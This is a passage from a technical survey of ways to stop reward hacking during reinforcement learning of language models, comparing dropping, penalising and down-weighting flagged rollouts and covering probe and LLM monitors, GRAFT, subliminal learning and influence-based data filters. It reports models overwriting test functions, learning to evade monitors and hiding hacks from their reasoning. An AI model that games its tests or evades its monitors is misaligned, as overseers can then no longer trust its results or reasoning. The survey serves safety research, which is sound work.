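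The rule also shows why hard problems are dangerous. If the model never solves a problem honestly, $p$ is zero, and when caught hacks are scored 0, a single missed hack is enough to make training favour hacking.

### A benchmark of dropping and penalising

*Steering RL Training*, which Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda published in December 2025, directly compares dropping flagged rollouts with penalising them. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 GRPO steps on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Each batch had 256 rollouts, 16 per problem. In the prompt, they named the function that tested the model's code but did not tell the model that it could replace that function.

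Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Without a filter, the model discovered the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of their responses to test problems that had the loophole. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

A correct solution earned 3 points and correctly formatted code earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a caught hack earned the same as a failed attempt. When Wong and colleagues used dropping instead, they removed the flagged rollouts from the reward comparison as well as from the update. They tested each method with several monitors and trained three models for each combination:

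| Monitor | Dropping | Penalising |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.9% hacking | About 0% hacking |
| Perfect labels with 10% or 30% flipped at random | Less protection than penalising | 15% hacking on average with 10% flipped, because one run hacked |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 1 of 3 runs hacked | 0% hacking |
| Language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 2 of 3 runs hacked | No run above 20% hacking |

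Hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 runs with dropping and one of the 15 with penalising. With perfect labels, both methods produced models that solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues could not explain this result, but it shows that stopping the hack need not reduce learning if the monitor is good enough.

A monitor's accuracy alone did not predict how well it prevented hacking. The probe was 80% accurate during the penalised runs but prevented hacking better than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. The language model's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. It mostly erred by flagging harmless rollouts, which hurt learning more than it encouraged hacking.

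### Why hacking returned under perfect dropping

The rise to 0.9% occurred even though no successful hack contributed to any update. The perfect monitor flagged a rollout only if its code passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. If the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, the rollout counted as correct and kept its reward. Training therefore continued to reinforce replacing the tests, and as the model did this more often, it also did it more often with wrong solutions.

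Suppose one of the two honest solutions in the group of 16 also replaces the tests. Dropping the hacks early gives that rollout an advantage of +2.24, and nothing discourages replacing the tests. Penalising the hacks gives it +2.65, but the four penalised hacks contribute −1.51, for a total of +1.13 towards replacing the tests. Penalising hacks therefore also discourages closely related behaviour. In the benchmark, attempts to replace the tests rose little or not at all under penalties.

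### What each method costs

GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so penalising a good solution by mistake discourages every part of it. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained by dropping flagged rollouts solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained by penalising them (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). Both methods did worse as the monitor became less accurate.

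Dropping too many rollouts is dangerous because any hacks the monitor misses become a larger share of the batch. Suppose a monitor drops 200 of 256 rollouts and misses six hacks. The hacks' share rises from 2% of the original batch to 11% of the remaining 56 rollouts. Correct solutions are rare on hard problems, so the hacks may be most of the successes left in the update. In one of the benchmark's probe runs, the monitor dropped more than half of the rollouts, and the few hacks it missed spread quickly. A run with the language model monitor failed in a similar way.

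*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in an adapted version of the same environment. Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models began hacking successfully sooner. A filter that discards too many honest solutions could therefore make hacking start earlier.

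Penalties can also be too small. In the one penalised run where hacking broke out, the monitor caught 90% of hacks, so a hack earned on average $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$ points. A failed attempt earned 0.5, so training favoured hacking on problems the model could not solve. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.10, but it would also have penalised wrongly flagged solutions more heavily.

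Comparing average rewards does not fully predict whether hacking will spread. With 30% of the labels flipped, hacks earned even more on average, yet none of the three penalised runs rose above 20% hacking. Hacks are so rare at first that whether one spreads may depend on chance. The benchmark's three runs per combination are too few to measure this risk precisely.

### Larger tests in 2026

Two workshop papers extend the benchmark. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) adds a medical chat task in which the model gets partial reward for agreeing with the patient. The paper's best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. An early version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a biography-writing task and reports that hacking rates of 70%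 to 100% fell to zero.

The full version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, from November 2026, reports less encouraging results. It used ten runs per setup and doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps. With a simple penalty, the model being trained hacked the reward in most coding runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model. In some runs, it had learned to avoid the monitor.

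Different training data may explain why this result differs from the probe's success in December. The earlier probe learned from responses that used this loophole and similar ones, while the later one learned from general examples of deception and related behaviour. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the same coding environment, it again suppressed hacking. But developers can collect such examples only after they have found the loophole, and by then they could usually close it.

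Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The simulated errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Four language model monitors also had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to remain more effective during training. With GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% with the weaker Qwen3 235B. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of rollouts may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter.

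The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty. Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking. Strong ones suppressed it better but made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. With the largest penalties that were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with models that gave almost no correct answers.

Dropping removed some of this pressure. With probes, dropping completely prevented the changes in the model's internal activity that made hacks harder to detect, although in some runs the model still found hacks that the probe had never detected. With language model monitors, dropping had no benefit. The paper therefore recommends dropping for probes, with a low threshold, which catches more hacks but causes more false alarms.

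Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, dropped the rollouts that probes flagged, and used a stronger language model for penalties:

| Task | Loophole | Monitor | Change in hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Half reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Probe, with dropping | −22.4 points |
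| Medical chat | Same | Language model, with penalties | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Extra reward for detail, even if false | Probe, with dropping | −9 points |
| Biographies | Same | Language model, with penalties | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both reductions brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. With that probe, dropping was slightly less effective than penalising.

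Filtering with the language model stopped the hacking in biographies, but the model being trained improved only about a third as much as it did without the loophole. The share of correct claims rose from 23% before training to 32%, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

### Lowering rewards with an internal signal

Wu and Tang developed a method called Advantage Modification that needs no labelled hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of honest and dishonest sentences about everyday situations, such as a worker solving customers' problems or closing their tickets unsolved to improve a metric. They used 60 of the pairs to calculate the average difference in a model's internal activity between the dishonest and honest sentences. This gives a "shortcut" direction, and a rollout's score is how far the model's activity points along it.

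Let $z_i$ be the score of rollout $i$ in standard deviations above its group's average. If $z_i$ is positive, the better version of the method changes the reward $r_i$ before computing the advantages:

$$r_i' = r_i\,(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Other rollouts keep their reward. For positive $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is between 0.5 and 1, so the coefficient $\alpha$ determines whether the method reduces a reward or reverses its sign. A hack with a reward of 3.5 and a $z$ of 1 gets 0.94 when $\alpha$ is 1, still more than the 0.5 a failed attempt gets. When $\alpha$ is 2, the hack gets −1.62.

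The experiments show the same difference. With Phi-4-mini, a model with about four billion parameters, hacking was still at 84.0% when $\alpha$ was 1 and the method only reduced the reward, but fell to 24.9% when $\alpha$ was 2 and the method penalised flagged rollouts.

| Model and training | Hacking | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, loophole, no filter | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, loophole, Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
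| Phi-4-mini, no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, loophole, no filter | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, loophole, Advantage Modification | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% |

A second version subtracted a fixed amount for each unit of $z$, regardless of the reward. It was much less effective, with hacking rates of 64.8% for Phi-4-mini and 47.8% for Llama. Wu and Tang explain that multiplying concentrates the penalty on high-reward rollouts, while subtracting also penalises rollouts that earned almost nothing.

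At an $\alpha$ of 2, the formula removes or reverses the reward of every rollout with an above-average score, even if the group contains no hacks. That should cause many false rejections. Yet in training without the loophole, the method hardly changed the share of LeetCode problems solved, which was 15.0% for Phi-4-mini and 6.8% for Llama. The paper also says the score is taken from the end of the prompt, where the model's activity is the same for every rollout in a group, so the actual calculation probably differs from the one described. Wu and Tang did not compare their method with ordinary penalties from a probe or language model, so it is unclear whether it works better.

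### Filtering once, before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, show that filtering these examples can prevent later hacking. In their number puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, and can cheat by changing the puzzle or the test.

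They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked in more than 96% of its responses by the end of reinforcement learning.

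Khalifa and colleagues then removed all the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning without filtering the rollouts. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any method they tried.

For comparison, they fine-tuned on the unfiltered examples and penalised hacks during reinforcement learning. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure 0, and a hack 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. All three penalties eventually brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The true success rate also recovered and kept improving. Even under the largest penalty, a hack earned more than a failure, so the penalty could discourage hacking only on problems that the model solved honestly more than a quarter of the time. This limitation mattered less here than it would on hard LeetCode problems, because the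 model became good at the puzzles.

Raising the penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

Filtering the examples requires a reliable check of each answer only once, whereas penalties require a check of every rollout throughout training. Here, comparing files was enough to check the rollouts because every hack changed a file. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the examples where possible and using penalties otherwise. But filtering would not have helped the two models that learned to hack without fine-tuning, and models can sometimes learn to hack even from examples that contain no hacks.

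### When the monitor misses a whole kind of hack

These penalties worked with a monitor that caught every hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on the same puzzles with a monitor that caught the model whenever it replaced the test with one that always passes, but caught no other hacks. Qwen3-8B stopped using the hack that the monitor could detect. It instead learned to remove one of the test's rules and did so in about 26% of its rollouts, so developers who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

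Ward and colleagues propose another option, GRAFT (unrelated to GRIFT, the method that clusters gradients). They add two sets of parameters to the model. Ordinary rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only one, with double weight. After training, the developers delete that set, which ideally removes the hacking too.

GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the average reward but does not lower their rewards. In the group of 16, hacks and honest solutions would each have an advantage of +1.72, but the hacks would affect only the removable parameters. Training therefore does not reward the model for switching to hacks that the monitor misses.

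Before deletion, the GRAFT model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its rollouts. After deletion, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's puzzle solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. With no intervention, the model hacked in most of its rollouts. When every rollout updated both sets, deleting one set left hacking at about 22%, so part of the reduction did not depend on the monitor. Separating the flagged rollouts removed nearly all of the remaining hacking.

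To use GRAFT, developers need an additional task without a loophole to train the parameters they intend to keep. For the puzzles, this task was a set of LeetCode problems. The model also continues to hack during training, which uses up rollouts that might have produced honest solutions.

### Filtering by the reliability of the reward

Some filters estimate whether a rollout's reward is reliable instead of looking for hacks. PF-PPO (Shen and Zhang, 2024) keeps more of the rollouts whose scores fall in ranges where the reward model is more reliable, often the highest and lowest scores. PROF (2025) compares the final result with scores for the individual reasoning steps. It favours correct answers with well-scored steps and wrong answers with badly scored ones.

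PF-PPO and PROF can both reduce noise, but a successful hack may have one of the highest rewards, so PF-PPO could keep it. PROF could reject a hack with poor reasoning, but probably not one with a convincing explanation.

### Choosing for a given monitor and share of hacks

The best choice depends on how common hacks are as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other rollouts, and that the model's honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. In a batch of 256, dropping the flagged rollouts would have these effects:

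| | 10 hacks in the batch | 128 hacks in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 9 | 115 |
| Other rollouts flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Share of the batch dropped | 8% | 47% |
| Hacks among successes before dropping | 17% | 83% |
| Hacks among successes after dropping | 2% | 34% |

When hacks are rare, dropping flagged rollouts is usually safer than penalising them. Most flagged rollouts are then harmless, so penalties would often discourage good behaviour, and the few missed hacks have little influence. The case for dropping is strongest with probes, because penalties can teach the model to evade them. The evidence for dropping is much weaker with language model monitors, where penalties from a more capable monitor have worked better.

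Once hacks are common, dropping flagged rollouts leaves too many hacks in the update. Penalising works better if the share of hacks the monitor misses is smaller than the model's honest success rate. In this example the monitor misses 10% of hacks, and honest attempts keep their reward about 19% of the time, so penalties would discourage hacking on average. They could still favour hacking on problems the model rarely solves. Replacing some of those problems with easier ones may help. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that, even without a monitor, only six of ten runs hacked on the easy problems, compared with all ten on the hard ones.

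If an exact check, such as a program that compares files, can identify the hack, penalising the rollout is usually the best choice however common hacks are, because false alarms are not a concern. The penalty should leave a caught hack with no more reward than an honest failure.

Down-weighting suits uncertain cases, such as rollouts with noisy influence scores, because wrongly down-weighting a good solution does less harm than dropping or penalising it. It is not enough on its own against a repeated hack, which still becomes more likely with every update. If the monitor is likely to miss whole kinds of hack and developers have related tasks without loopholes, GRAFT is a better choice than dropping, down-weighting or penalising.

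Developers can change methods during training, but they need to watch more than the number of hacks the monitor reports. A sharp rise in the share of dropped rollouts can mean that hacks are spreading or that the monitor has become less accurate. In either case, it is safer to pause and have people check a sample of flagged and accepted rollouts than to continue training on the few that remain.

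## Why filtered data can still teach reward hacking

Most of the monitors in the previous section look for visible signs of a hack, such as a replaced test function. But a rollout can make a model more likely to hack even if it contains no successful hack, which is why hacking slowly rose in Wong and colleagues' benchmark even when every rollout with a successful hack was dropped. In a separate 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model only on honest solutions, and it hacked more often afterwards.

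### Training on honest solutions

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with the tests for each one, and made one of the tests wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, for example, but a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack. They prepared the training data in four steps:

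1. They added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem, that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this prompt, 28% of the responses were hacks.
2. They generated ten responses to each problem and used a language model judge to select honest ones.
3. They removed any remaining hacks and checked the data by hand, which turned up two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 samples.
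4. They deleted the system prompt from the samples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the rest, including the reasoning that came before the code.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Training on honest responses without changing the prompt reduced hacking.

The model probably learns reward hacking from the reasoning traces in the training data. In half of the traces, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, it considered a workaround for the faulty test before writing the correct function. Training on such samples without the system prompt teaches the model to think about passing the tests even when it isn't told to.

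A made-up example shows how this can outweigh the honest code. Suppose that training brings the share of attempts in which a model focuses on the tests to 50%, and makes a hack less likely when it does:

| | Attempts that focus on the tests | Hacks among those | Hacks among the others | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Model B before training | 80% | 40% | 2% | 32.4% |
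| Either model after training | 50% | 30% | 2% | 16% |

Hacking nearly tripled in model A and halved in model B. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's samples, the results were also mixed: hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model trains on each rollout with the prompt that produced it. This is closer to the version of the experiment where hacking fell. The risk is greater when developers collect responses with one prompt and train on them with another. The researchers tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why current frontier models hack.

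### Objections to the experiment

Some readers suspected that hacks had slipped past the judge. The researchers replied that they had checked much of the small dataset by hand. They had first seen the effect in the multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

Another reader suggested that filtering out the hacks had mostly removed problems that were easy to hack, leaving samples where the model talked about passing the tests but had little opportunity to hack. Generating ten responses per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem with many hacks usually gets at least one honest response.

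Others found the result unsurprising because developers already use a similar technique to make a model behave as if it had a helpful prompt. The researchers agreed that their method was a variant of this technique, but they were surprised that its effect could outweigh that of training on only honest answers.

The researchers also reported, as a secondary claim, that training on honest samples without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. But the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, which weakens the claim because the model may have learned to hack mainly when told to.

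The most useful missing test is to train on the code without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. One of them also predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. Without such tests, the role of the reasoning is still an inference, although the results with other models support it.

### Subliminal learning

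In the honest-solutions experiment, a careful reader could have found suspicious reasoning in some of the samples. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several small models:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
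2. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its preferences with 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf in 8.9% of its responses before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Filtering the numbers for references to wolves could not have prevented this increase.

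The effect is fragile, however. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapters, which limits how complex a change they can make. The 50.4% rate came from rank 32, while ranks 4 and 512 gave 9.1% and 10.3%. Fine-tuning all the model's parameters removed the effect, and so did small changes to the context. The student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Nief and colleagues tested it with an empty one, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

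Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher that it loves an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity but kept its prompt, the preference almost stopped passing to the student. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

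This also explains why the teacher and student usually must be the same model. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so one model's numbers carry little information about another's. Reinforcement learning meets this condition because a model learns from its own rollouts. But the model has no new trait to pass to itself unless something else, such as a different prompt, influenced the rollouts. The honest-solutions experiment met both conditions, and the researchers think subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini. The idea that a tendency to hack could spread this way during reinforcement learning is conjecture.

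### Documents that only describe reward hacking

A model can also learn from descriptions of hacking. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, generated two sets of documents about an imaginary version of Claude. In one set, Claude often hacks its reward, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains an example of a hack, and both use words related to reward hacking about equally often. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that slightly encouraged hacking:

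| Model | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models were exceptions. In one, the first set did not increase hacking, and in the other, the second set did not reduce it.

The researchers also tested Haiku on Python problems whose test function it could overwrite, after brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The model that had read about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without extra documents. It was the only model that succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

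More realistic training afterwards removed the increase in overwriting. Small increases in milder hacking remained, some of which may be due to chance. But another experiment suggests that documents can have a delayed effect. The researchers used supervised training to bring reward-seeking down to very low levels, then ran reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. Models that had been trained on documents in which Claude hacks sought reward substantially more often than the others. A test before the reinforcement learning would have missed most of this difference.

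These effects came from training on a lot of text. The "Claude hacks" set contained 150 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. Hu, Wright and colleagues call their work preliminary and note that smaller or more realistic sets might have different effects.

### What happens when a penalty reaches the reasoning

The honest-solutions experiment might suggest that developers should also penalise suspicious reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where this happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures for this case describe a small training run that was not part of any production model. They come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

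Over this run, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Developers who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a small improvement while hacking increased.

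Dropping rollouts that mention a hack would cause part of the same problem. As the earlier group of 16 showed, dropping some hacks before computing the advantages, or setting their reward to 0, increases the advantage of any hack the filter misses. If the filter relies on the reasoning, it misses the hacks the model doesn't mention there, so training favours hacking without mentioning it.

Penalising revealed hacks, unlike dropping them, also gives them a negative advantage, which directly trains the model not to discuss openly what it is doing. Silent hacking would therefore probably spread more slowly with dropping, although Google's run did not test this. Checking the solutions themselves would avoid favouring silence, because it would catch both revealed and silent hacks.

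The problem also does not arise when developers filter a fixed dataset once. Removing suspicious reasoning from the 146 honest samples would not have taught GPT-4o-mini to hide its reasoning, because the model trained on the filtered data would not have generated any further samples.

### Filtering by content or by effect

A content-based filter uses only the sample. An effect-based filter, such as one based on the first-order gradient score, also uses the model's current parameters and a trusted reference, so the same sample can get different scores for different models.

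The effect of training data can depend on the model. The 146 honest samples increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1, so any fixed rule that judged them by content would have been wrong for one of the two models. Subliminal learning is an even clearer case, since the same number lists can change one model's preferences and leave another's unchanged.

The Anthropic documents are different because a content-based filter could separate the two sets by how they describe Claude. A monitor that checks for hacks would accept both sets, and a keyword search would reject both, including the one that reduced hacking. A language model could easily tell which version of Claude the documents described, but developers would need to know in advance that such descriptions matter.

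### Tests of effect-based filters

The most direct comparison concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

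| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential, by influence score | about 40% |
| Least influential, by influence score | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by content classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by content classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores contained information that the content classifier missed. But dropping the 20% of examples with the highest scores lowered misalignment by only five points, and training on just the 5% with the lowest scores still produced a misaligned model. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, which supports judging a sample by its effect on a particular model.

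An effect-based filter doesn't always need gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a model's internal activity on a sample with a direction for a trait such as "evil" roughly approximates an influence score. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161, and the results were comparable in many settings. *DataShield* (2026) uses a similar score to find ordinary-looking fine-tuning samples that weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-risk samples made attacks much more successful, while using the 1,000 lowest-risk ones preserved the model's safety.

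*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested influence scores on subliminal learning, using three models and three animals for each. The results varied widely by model and animal. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a preference for dogs, the 30% of samples with the highest scores were enough to produce the full effect, and training only on low-scoring samples pushed the preference below its original level. The method worked less well for elephants. With OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole samples were nearly useless for every animal except dogs.

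Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, probably because only a few numbers in each list carry the trait. Token scoring with EK-FAC, the influence function approximation from earlier sections, had some success in every setting. Plain gradient comparisons had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings, counting both samples and tokens. In some cases, training on the lowest-scoring tokens taught the preference about as well as training on the highest-scoring ones, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why.

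These tests also gave the filter an advantage it would not have during training. The researchers knew which animal to look for, and they calculated the scores with a model that already had the preference. A filter has to reject data before the model acquires the trait, and possibly before anyone knows what the trait is.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why an early score might fail. The researchers gave the teacher a known steering vector $\Delta$ and trained only a matching vector in the student. Near the start of training, the average step points approximately along $F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly each part of the vector affects the model's predictions of the numbers. This direction can be quite different from that of $\Delta$.

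For example, suppose that $\Delta$ is $(1,3)$ and that the numbers depend ten times as strongly on the first component as on the second. The first step then points along $(10,3)$. Suppose also that raising the second component strengthens the trait and raising the first weakens it by the same amount. The first step changes the trait in proportion to $3-10=-7$, so a one-step score would predict that the data weakens it. But continued training brings the student to $(1,3)$, where the trait is stronger by $3-1=2$.

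Applying the inverse of $F$ turns $(10,3)$ back into $(1,3)$. EK-FAC makes a similar correction, which may be why it did better than plain gradient comparisons in tests by Weckbecker and colleagues. Chen, Ding and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the first step, which brought the step closer to the teacher's vector for all five traits. However, they tuned the correction using the known vector, and ordinary training still recovered the vector more accurately.

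We can only guess whether effect-based scores would have caught the other cases. A trial run on the whole dataset of honest solutions would have revealed the harm, since that is essentially how the researchers discovered it. Finding the responsible samples is harder. If the reference is the gradient for hacks minus the gradient for honest responses, reasoning about the tests might score high. Scoring each token separately could then allow that reasoning to be removed while keeping the honest code.

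Each of the Anthropic documents probably has too small an effect to measure reliably, but scores for large groups of them might separate the two sets. A short forecast could still miss the difference that appeared only after reinforcement learning.

In Google's case, an effect-based score would need a reference that detects hacks from the solutions themselves. If the reference counted only hacks mentioned in the reasoning, a rollout that taught the model to hack without mentioning it could look like an improvement.

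## Measuring how much genuine improvement a filter blocks

Developers can easily count the rollouts a filter rejects, but they cannot see what the model would have learned from them. The amount of genuine improvement the filter blocks depends on how many of the rejected rollouts were honest, and on whether those were ordinary attempts or rare successes.

### How the share of hacks changes the errors

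Suppose, as in the earlier batch of 256, that a filter catches 90% of hacks and wrongly rejects 5% of honest rollouts. Its results for 10,000 rollouts depend on how many of them are hacks:

| Share of hacks | Hacks rejected | Honest rollouts rejected | False rejections among all rejections | Hacks among the remaining rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% | 2.6% |
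| 60% | 5,400 | 200 | 4% | 13.6% |

In all three rows, the filter keeps 10% of the hacks and 95% of the honest rollouts, so it divides the ratio of hacks to honest rollouts by 9.5. This ratio starts out low, which makes early filtering safer but also means that most early rejections are of honest rollouts.

The imbalance is greatest at the start of training. In *Steering RL Training*, before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses, or 9 in 10,000. The filter above would reject about 8 of those 9, along with 500 honest rollouts. Developers who saw that 98% of the flags were false might relax the filter when it offers the most protection.

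An average false rejection rate can also hide a serious loss. Suppose that 100 of the 9,800 honest rollouts in the first row are the model's first solutions to hard problems. If the filter rejects all 100 and 4% of the others, its false rejection rate is still only 5%.

*TRUER* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in a method that rewards the model's most common answer to each problem, even when that answer is wrong. A learned filter removed 73% of the wrong rewards and kept 98% of the right ones, but it kept only 82% of the groups of rollouts that provided a learning signal. A rule that required at least 24 matching answers removed 88% of the wrong rewards and kept 77% of the right ones, but only 46% of those groups. Measuring only the share of correct rewards kept can therefore understate how much learning a filter blocks.

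### Why rare examples look like outliers

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a better definition of an outlier would not solve this problem. Many datasets have a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose one kind appears only once among $n$ training samples. That sample is worth learning from if its kind makes up about $1/n$ of future cases and nearly useless if its kind is much rarer, but one appearance is not enough to tell which is true.

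Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a kind of example. The chance that this kind appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the average frequency of the kinds that appear once is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman proves that each of these samples that a learner gets wrong raises its expected error by at least $c$ relative to the best possible learner. In one example, the learner sees 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

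Learning from such samples can help even when some labels are wrong, if the observed label is more likely to be right than any alternative. By the same reasoning, a surprising success that is probably genuine would be worth keeping. But Feldman's theory assumes a fixed dataset, where a wrong label does limited harm. In reinforcement learning, a rewarded hack appears more often in later batches, so developers should require better than even odds that a success is genuine before keeping it.

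Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained thousands of models on random subsets of the data and gave each image a memorisation score, which is how much more often models label the image correctly when they have trained on it than when they have not. About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images were therefore more useful overall than random ones, even though they included mislabelled images as well as unusual ones.

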